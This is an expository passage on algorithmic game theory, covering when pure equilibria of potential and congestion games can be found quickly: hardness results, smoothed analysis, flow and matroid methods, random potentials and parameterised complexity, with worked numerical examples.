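The algorithms for polynomial delays need each extra user to raise a delay by at most a bounded factor. If a delay is a polynomial of degree $d$ with no negative coefficients, one more user multiplies it by at most $2^d$, so a linear delay can at most double. A negative constant removes this limit. For example, a delay of $100k - 100$ for $k$ users is 0 for one user and 100 for two. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with such delays, finding an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable $\alpha$.

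High-degree polynomials can be just as steep. Scheder and Tantow replace the clause costs in their game with values of a single function $f$, chosen so that $f(x+1) \ge (1+\alpha) f(x)$ throughout the range they use. An exponential function easily satisfies this condition. The polynomial $x^d$ satisfies it only if $d$ is large enough, since $(x+1)/x$ gets closer to 1 as $x$ grows. For a game with $m$ clauses, a degree of $5m \ln(1+\alpha)$ is enough, which is about 550 for 100 clauses and $\alpha = 2$.

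| Delays | Finding an α-approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Linear, no negative coefficients | polynomial time for factors above 1.61 |
| Polynomial of fixed degree, no negative coefficients | polynomial time for a constant factor |
| Linear with negative constants | PLS-complete for every factor |
| Polynomial, with a degree that grows with the game | PLS-complete for every factor |
| Exponential or step functions | PLS-complete for every factor |

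### Random noise

The hardness proofs require games whose delays differ by enormous factors. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) shows that random noise makes such games rare. In its model, the scaled delays are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with probability density at most $\phi$. When $\phi = 1$, the delays are uniformly random, and larger values allow them to concentrate around chosen numbers.

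Suppose players move only if they can divide their cost by more than $1+\varepsilon$. Each move then saves the mover at least a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the smallest delay, $d_{\min}$. With $n$ players and $m$ resources, the potential is at most $nm$ times the largest delay, $d_{\max}$, so play stops after at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) nm \, \frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}$$

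moves. In the hard games, this ratio of delays is exponentially large. With noise, the probability that any given delay is below a small number $\delta$ is at most $\phi\delta$, so a very small $d_{\min}$ is unlikely.

The possibility of an extremely small delay still matters, because the bound on the number of moves is inversely proportional to $d_{\min}$. But there is also a bound that doesn't depend on the delays. The potential falls with every move and depends only on how many players use each resource, so there can be at most $(n+1)^m$ moves. Combining the two bounds shows that the expected number of moves is at most of order $\phi n^2 m^3/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

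This holds for every starting profile and every order of moves. It also holds for games in which players choose routes through a network, because the bound does not depend on the number of strategies.

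## In which potential games can a pure equilibrium be found quickly?

In some potential games, we can find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time without approximation or noise. In some of these games, improving play is always short, so we can simply follow the moves. In others, improving play can take exponentially many moves, but another algorithm finds an equilibrium directly. For example, dynamic programming does this when the players are arranged on a line.

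The line belongs to a larger easy class. According to Heimann and colleagues, Dumrauf and Monien gave a polynomial-time method for finding a pure equilibrium in every identical-interest game in which players interact in pairs and each interacts with at most two others, however many strategies they have. Dumrauf and Monien also proved that the problem is PLS-complete if players may interact with three others and have six strategies.

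### Travellers with the same origin and destination

When all travellers in a network share an origin and a destination, we can find an equilibrium by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. In this problem, each road has a capacity and a cost per unit, and the goal is to send a given number of units from one point to another at the lowest total cost. Algorithms can solve it in polynomial time even when the costs have many digits.

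Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road by $n$ parallel copies, where $n$ is the number of travellers. Each copy can carry one unit, and the copies' weights are the road's delays $d(1), d(2), \dots, d(n)$. They then send $n$ units from the origin to the destination with the smallest possible total weight. If $k$ units use a road, a minimum-weight flow puts them on its $k$ lightest copies, which adds $d(1) + \dots + d(k)$ to the total. The road adds the same amount to Rosenthal's potential, so a minimum-weight flow minimises the potential. Since all capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-weight flow consists of whole units, and each unit follows one traveller's route.

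In the three-player network used earlier, the five roads become fifteen copies. A standard method sends the units one at a time, each by the lowest-cost route still available. A unit may travel backwards along a road that an earlier unit used, which cancels the earlier use and subtracts its cost.

| Unit | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S–X–Y–T | $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$ |
| 2 | S–X–T | $3 + 2 = 5$ |
| 3 | S–Y, back to X, then X–T | $4 - 1 + 3 = 6$ |

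The total is 15, the lowest value of the potential. The third unit cancels the first unit's use of the road from X to Y, leaving two travellers on S–X–T and one on S–Y–T.

Without refunds, the third unit would take S–X–T at a cost of 8, for a total of 17. This is the profile from which A moved to S–Y–T in the earlier example, so it is not an equilibrium. Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues note in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* that a simple greedy algorithm finds an equilibrium on series-parallel networks, which we can build from single roads by joining networks end to end or side by side. This network is not series-parallel because of the road from X to Y.

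The method requires delays that do not fall as more people use a road. If a road's delay is 6 for one user and 3 each for two, the flow would send a single user along the copy with delay 3 and count a delay of 3 instead of 6.

Improving play can still be very slow in network games where all players share the same endpoints. Ackermann and colleagues showed this by embedding network games with different endpoints into particular starting profiles of games with shared endpoints. From some of these profiles, every sequence of best responses that reaches an equilibrium is exponentially long, even though the flow calculation finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

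### Different endpoints and different weights

Suppose A travels from $S_1$ to $T_1$ and B from $S_2$ to $T_2$. A flow that sends one unit out of each origin and one into each destination may send A's unit to $T_2$. To prevent this, we would have to keep a separate flow for each traveller, with all the flows drawing on the same copies. The minimum-cost combination may then split a traveller between several routes, which is not a profile of the game.

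Other ways of minimising the potential are unlikely to be fast either. In the grid networks that Ackermann and colleagues built from Max-Cut, the potential is a constant plus the total edge weight minus half the weight of the cut, so minimising it would solve the NP-hard maximum cut problem. In the triangle with edge weights 4, 3 and 2, for example, the best cut weighs 7, so the minimum potential without the constant is $9 - 3.5 = 5.5$.

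When travellers have different weights, finding an equilibrium can be hard even if they all share an origin and destination. Fotakis and colleagues proved that the problem is then PLS-complete, even on series-parallel networks with delays proportional to the total weight on each road.

Fotakis and colleagues also studied networks in which every road's delay equals the load on it and travellers have different endpoints. If all travellers have weight 1, the potential is at most $n(n+1)/2$ per road, so with thirty travellers and fifty roads, play stops within 23,250 moves. If the weights can be very large, finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete. The proof starts from a version of Max-Cut in which each edge's weight is the product of the weights of its two ends. They first had to prove that this version is PLS-complete.

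### One resource per player

Improving play is always short when each strategy is a single resource, such as one café or one machine. Ackermann and colleagues credit Ieong and others with proving that play then stops after at most $n^2 m$ best responses, where $m$ is the number of resources. This bound holds however large the delays are.

The proof replaces each delay by its rank. Suppose three people each choose one of two cafés, with these waiting times in minutes:

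| | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Café 2 | 5 | 700 | 80,000 |

When all six waiting times are ranked together from shortest to longest, café 1's times become 1, 3 and 6, and café 2's become 2, 4 and 5. A player deciding whether to switch compares only two waiting times, so replacing times with ranks doesn't change which moves are improving. If everyone starts in café 1 and one person moves to café 2, the original potential falls from 1,000,011 to 16, and the potential computed from ranks falls from 10 to 6.

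There are at most $nm$ different delays, so no rank exceeds $nm$. The potential is the sum of $n$ ranks, one for each player, so it is at most $n^2 m$. Each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so play stops within $n^2 m$ moves. With thirty players and fifty resources, that is at most 45,000 moves, even if the delays have sixty binary digits.

If delays never fall with use, adding the players one at a time is faster still. Milchtaich proved that this takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps, or 465 for thirty players. When a new player joins a resource, one of its users may want to leave. That user's move puts one extra person on another resource, whose users may then want to leave too. Only one resource at a time has more users than before the newcomer arrived. A player who has just moved is on that resource, so it never becomes less attractive to them, and they never move again. Each arrival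 therefore causes at most one move by each player present. The argument also works when players disagree about the delays, as in the earlier game with three cafés.

### Spanning trees and matroids

Ackermann and colleagues extended the bound of $n^2 m$ to games in which each strategy is a basis of a matroid. A standard example of a basis is a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the towns in a network without forming a loop. If a player must connect the towns A, B, C and D using some of the links AB, BC, CD, DA and AC, every spanning tree has three links.

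A set of links is independent if it contains no loop. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is larger than another, we can add some link from the larger set to the smaller one without creating a loop. Any family of sets with these two properties is a matroid. Its largest independent sets are called bases, and their size is the rank of the matroid. The sets of exactly $k$ resources are the bases of another matroid, as when a player must run $k$ tasks on $k$ different servers.

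Routes through a network are generally not the bases of a matroid, because all bases of a matroid have the same size and routes can have different numbers of roads. In the three-player network, S–X–T has two roads and S–X–Y–T has three.

Ranking the delays still works for spanning trees because a best response consists of separate swaps, none of which makes the player worse off. Suppose a player uses AB, BC and CD, with delays 9, 4 and 7, and would face delays of 5 on DA and 6 on AC. The best response is BC, DA and AC, which lowers the total from 20 to 15. We can pair each new link with an old one that could replace it in the new tree: DA (5) with CD (7), and AC (6) with AB (9). The new link in each pair must have a lower or equal delay, because otherwise undoing that swap would give a tree with a lower total delay.

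Each pair compares two single delays, so the comparisons still hold when we replace the delays with their ranks. At least one comparison is strict because the player's total delay falls, so the sum of ranks also falls. In the example, where we rank five delays, the sum drops from $5 + 1 + 4 = 10$ to $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$.

If every player's strategy has at most $k$ resources, the potential computed from ranks adds up at most $nk$ ranks, each at most $nm$. Play therefore stops after at most

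$$n^2 m k$$

best responses. Thirty players who each connect twenty towns using some of fifty links need at most 855,000. This holds for any delays, whether they rise or fall with use.

The bound does not cover every improving move. Suppose a player must choose two of four resources with delays 1, 5, 6 and 9. Switching from 5 and 6 to 1 and 9 lowers the cost from 11 to 10, but the ranks add up to 5 before and after. The best response, 1 and 5, lowers the sum of the ranks to 3.

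Finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is NP-hard even in spanning-tree games. Ackermann and colleagues take a graph with $n$ towns and $n$ players, and make a link free only if exactly $n - 1$ players use it. If some loop visits every town once, the players can each use all of the loop except one link, each leaving out a different one. Everyone then has zero cost, so this is an equilibrium. Conversely, if everyone has zero cost, the players' $n(n-1)$ choices cover exactly $n$ links, which connect all the towns and so contain one loop. A link outside that loop would be in every player's tree, so it would have $n$ users and not be free. All $n$ links therefore lie on the loop, which visits every town once. So the lowest total cost of an equilibrium is zero exactly when such a loop exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

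Anagnostides and colleagues proved that polynomial-time algorithms can find a pure perfect equilibrium, as well as an ordinary one, in games where all players have the same matroid strategies or the same origin and destination in a network. They also constructed potential games in which best responses reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly but take exponentially long to reach a perfect one, and others in which the opposite is true.

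### When one resource competes with two

When a player switches from one resource to two, the player's delay can fall without lowering the potential computed from ranks. Suppose resource $a$ has delay 10, while $b$ and $c$ have delays 4 and 5. A player who can use either $a$ alone or $b$ and $c$ together gains by switching from $a$ to the pair, since $4 + 5 = 9$. But $a$ has rank 3, and the ranks of $b$ and $c$ also add up to $1 + 2 = 3$, so the potential does not fall.

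Suppose we remove every strategy that contains another strategy, since no player needs those when delays are non-negative. Ackermann and colleagues proved that if the remaining strategies are not the bases of a matroid, they include a choice of this kind, between one resource $a$ and two resources $b$ and $c$. We can fix the delays of the player's other resources so that the best response depends only on whether the delay of $a$ is more or less than the total delay of $b$ and $c$.

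They then combined such players into a binary counter. Each digit is represented by a group of players. Before a digit changes from 0 to 1, its group passes through a state that resets all lower digits to 0, and the lower digits then count up again. With $n$ digits, the counter runs from 0 to $2^n - 1$. Each digit needs a number of players of order $n$, so the game with $N$ players has a best-response sequence of length exponential in $\sqrt{N}$.

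The matroid condition is therefore necessary if a guarantee of short play is to depend only on the structure of each player's own strategies. The construction allows any overlap between players' resources and any non-negative delays that never fall with use, so a particular type of non-matroid game may still have short play. The theorem also covers only the length of play, so other algorithms may be fast, as minimum-cost flow is when all travellers have the same start and destination.

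A small departure from the matroid condition can make the problem hard. In overlay network design, each player builds a spanning tree on some of the points in a communication network, but each link of the tree is a fixed path of several cables. Two links may share a cable, whether they belong to the same player or to different players. Ackermann and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of these games is PLS-complete.

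### Adding noise to the payoffs

The algorithms for flows and matroids work on every game of their type. To find out whether slow games are typical, researchers use smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. An opponent chooses the worst possible game, a small random amount is added to each payoff, and researchers study how long improving play lasts in the resulting game.

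*Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies Max-Cut when each edge weight is drawn independently from a distribution on $[-1, 1]$ with density at most $\phi$. When $\phi = 1/2$, the weights are uniform on this interval.

*Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) gives a weighted Max-Cut game that illustrates how much noise can matter. The game has 804 players, each with at most four neighbours. From its starting profile, there is exactly one improving move at every step, and play takes about $3 \times 10^{48}$ moves. To add noise, one can scale the weights so that the largest is 1, then add to each a random amount drawn uniformly from an interval of width 0.01, so that $\phi = 100$.

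A player's gain from switching depends on which neighbours are on the same side. With four neighbours there are 16 possibilities, so the game has at most 12,864 possible gains. Each lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $100\varepsilon$, so with 99% probability every improving move gains at least about $8 \times 10^{-9}$. The game has 1,303 edges, so the cut's weight can rise by at most about 1,300. In that case, play stops within about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ moves, wherever it starts and whatever order the players move in.

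The same counting argument works if players have at most about $\log_2 n$ neighbours, because each then has at most about $n$ possible gains. Elsässer and Tscheuschner had proved a polynomial bound for this case. But a player with 999 neighbours has $2^{999}$ possible gains, and some will almost certainly be tiny.

### Long runs of tiny gains

For arbitrary graphs, Etscheid and Röglin analyzed sequences of moves instead of single moves. The weight of a cut is at most of order $n^2$, so very long play must contain long runs in which every gain is tiny. Such runs are unlikely, even though a single tiny gain may be likely somewhere in the game.

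The probability that all the gains in a run of $\ell$ moves lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ is at most $(\phi\varepsilon)^r$, where $r$ is the largest number of gains we can choose so that none can be computed from the other chosen ones by adding and subtracting. The exponent would be $\ell$ if the gains were independent, but $r$ can be smaller because the same weights appear in many gains.

The gains also depend on which sides the players who don't move are on, and there may be exponentially many such arrangements. To remove this dependence, Etscheid and Röglin add the gains from two consecutive moves by the same player. If player 1 switches sides and later switches back, the weights of the edges to neighbours who stayed put cancel out, so the sum depends only on neighbours who moved in between.

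They proved that any $5n$ consecutive moves contain a run of some length $\ell$ for which $r$ is at least of order $\ell / \log n$. There are at most $(2n)^\ell$ ways to choose the movers and their starting sides. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/(\phi\, n^{c \log n})$ for a large enough constant $c$, it is therefore very unlikely that any such run has only gains below $\varepsilon$. With high probability, every $5n$ moves raise the weight by at least $\varepsilon$, so play lasts at most $\phi\, n^{O(\log n)}$ moves.

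Chen and colleagues improved this to $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. They first showed that $\ell/\log n$ is the best possible value for runs of consecutive moves, so they had to allow for skipping some moves within a run. Skipping a move can change the sum for a pair of moves around it, and most of the proof is about choosing moves that leave enough of these sums unchanged. For 1,000 players, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $n^{\sqrt{\log_2 n}}$ is about $3 \times 10^9$, compared with about $10^{301}$ profiles. The actual bounds are larger because of the constants in the exponents.

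The bound of Chen and colleagues also covers identical-interest games in which each player has two strategies and the payoff is a sum of randomly weighted functions, each depending on the strategies of two players. The hub game and other games with exponentially long paths have this form, so adding enough noise to every weight almost always eliminates their long paths.

*Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves that play takes at most on the order of $\phi\, n^{7.83}$ moves, a polynomial bound, when every two players are neighbours and noise affects every pair. With three sides to choose from instead of two, its bound is still polynomial, but the exponent is 99.1, so it gives little indication of how long play really takes.

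*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) extends these results to coordination games on graphs where each player has a fixed number of strategies and noise affects every payoff. The table gives the best bounds for exact equilibria as of late 2026. "Quasi-polynomial" means $n$ raised to a power that grows like a power of $\log n$.

| Game with noise | Everyone interacts | Any graph |
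|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | order of $\phi\, n^{7.83}$ | $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| Coordination, fixed number of strategies | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |

Nobody has shown that the quasi-polynomial bounds are necessary, and a polynomial bound for Max-Cut on every graph remains possible.

### Congestion games with noise

Giannakopoulos proved that noise in the delays makes approximate equilibria easy to reach in every congestion game. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) identifies a family of network games, called "compact", in which noise also helps with exact equilibria. In these games, each player has at most $A$ routes that can ever be best responses, and each of these routes has at most $B$ roads. Even in these games, finding an equilibrium without noise can be PLS-hard.

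A count like the one for Max-Cut shows why short routes matter. When a player switches between two such routes, the saving depends on the number of users on at most $2B$ roads, so each pair of routes has at most $n^{2B}$ possible savings. If $A$ and $B$ are fixed, the game has polynomially many possible savings, and noise is likely to keep all of them away from zero. On long routes, the saving is the difference between two sums of many delays, which can be close to zero in exponentially many ways.

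### When three players may move together

Some kinds of local search can be slow even with noise. Michel and Scott showed this for Max-Cut when up to three players may switch sides together if doing so increases the weight of the cut. A profile that no such group can improve is also a pure equilibrium, since a group may consist of one player.

One construction gives graphs with on the order of $n$ players that, with high probability, have sequences of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ moves even when the weights and the starting profile are uniformly random. The exponent grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The construction gave the first proof that noise can fail to make a local search method for Max-Cut efficient.

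The construction adds and subtracts random weights. Choosing a plus or minus sign for each of $k$ weights gives $2^k$ possible totals, and with high probability some total comes within an exponentially small distance of any target in a wide range. Michel and Scott can therefore make the gains of chosen moves extremely small but positive by arranging which players are on which side. The noise supplies the fine differences that an opponent would otherwise have to build into the weights.

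In these long sequences, groups of three sometimes move when one of their members could have raised the weight more by moving alone. Michel and Scott leave open whether play is fast if players always make the move with the largest gain. For pairs of players in complete graphs, a quasi-polynomial bound holds if two players never move together when one of them would do better alone.

### Random potentials

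Instead of disturbing a badly chosen game, we can draw the whole game at random. Durand and Gaujal (2016), in *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*, give each profile an independent random potential and let the players take turns making best responses. With $N$ players and $A$ strategies each, the worst case is $N A^{N-1}$ turns, about 16 billion for thirty players with two strategies. On average, the number of profiles that play visits is only

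$$\ln N + c,$$

where $c$ is at most about 1.78. For thirty players this is at most about five, and for a thousand players less than nine. The number of strategies makes almost no difference.

To see why, we can rescale the potential so that its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current value is $y$, the next player has $A - 1$ alternatives, and none of them is better with probability $v = y^{A-1}$. If one is better, the player moves to the best of them, and the new value of $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between the old one and 1. Each move therefore multiplies the gap $1 - v$ by a random number between 0 and 1. Play is likely to stop once the gap is about $1/N$, because there is then a good chance that none of the other players finds anything better. Reaching that gap takes about $\ln N$ moves on average.

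Durand and Gaujal also proved that no local search algorithm finds an equilibrium of these random games faster than best responses in turn.

An equilibrium is easy to find in a game with an independent random potential partly because there are so many. A profile has $N(A-1)$ neighbours, so its potential is higher than all of theirs with probability $1/(N(A-1)+1)$. With thirty players and two strategies, about 35 million of the billion profiles are equilibria on average. In a road network or a Max-Cut game, the potentials of neighbouring profiles are closely related, since one player's switch changes only a few terms of the potential. An independent random potential also has no short description, so we can learn little about concise games from these averages.

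Simultaneous best responses can also be fast. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compared them with softmax policy gradient, in which players gradually shift probability towards better strategies. In simulated games with at least three players and nearly a common potential, simultaneous best responses reached an equilibrium much faster. The gradient method tended to end at equilibria with somewhat higher payoffs, but best responses gave a higher average payoff during play.

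### Few distinct weights and nearby equilibria

A pure equilibrium may also be quick to find when some feature of the game is small, even if the game itself is large. Parameterised complexity measures running time in terms of both the input length $n$ and a second number $k$ that describes such a feature. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a fixed power of $n$, for some function $f$. A running time of $2^k n^2$ meets this definition, but $n^k$ does not because its exponent grows with $k$.

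*A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the whole search for a local optimum. The algorithm must output a sequence of improving steps from a given starting solution to a local optimum, but it may choose the steps. A fast algorithm for this task would give players an order in which to move. The task is harder than finding just any equilibrium, and no algorithm can finish it in polynomial time when every sequence is exponentially long, as in the five-strategy line game.

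They proved that the task is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter $k$ is the number of distinct weights. One of their two problems is a weighted version of FLIP, in which a solution's value is the total weight of the circuit's outputs that equal 1. In the other, the goal is to find a set of items with high or low total weight, and each step swaps at most a fixed number of items.

The result for swaps uses a technique by Frank and Tardos that replaces large weights with smaller ones without changing which steps are improvements. Suppose the items have only the weights 3, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and a step exchanges one item for at most two others. We can replace the weights with 1, 3 and 7, because each weight is still more than twice the next smaller one. With $n$ items, the total weight is at most $7n$ instead of a million times $n$. Every improving step changes the total by at least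 1, so no sequence of improving steps is longer than $7n$. With $k$ distinct weights, the bound is $n$ times a number that depends only on $k$ and the size of the swaps.

Ganian and colleagues also asked whether it helps to know that a local optimum is only $k$ improving steps away. With 100 possible moves at each step, trying every sequence of ten steps means checking up to $10^{20}$ sequences. They proved that neither problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $k$ unless FPT = W[1], which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

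In these cases, a short path of improving steps exists and each step is easy to find, but choosing the right steps is hard. The result applies only to algorithms that must output the path, so it does not rule out an algorithm that finds an equilibrium another way, as minimum-cost flow does.
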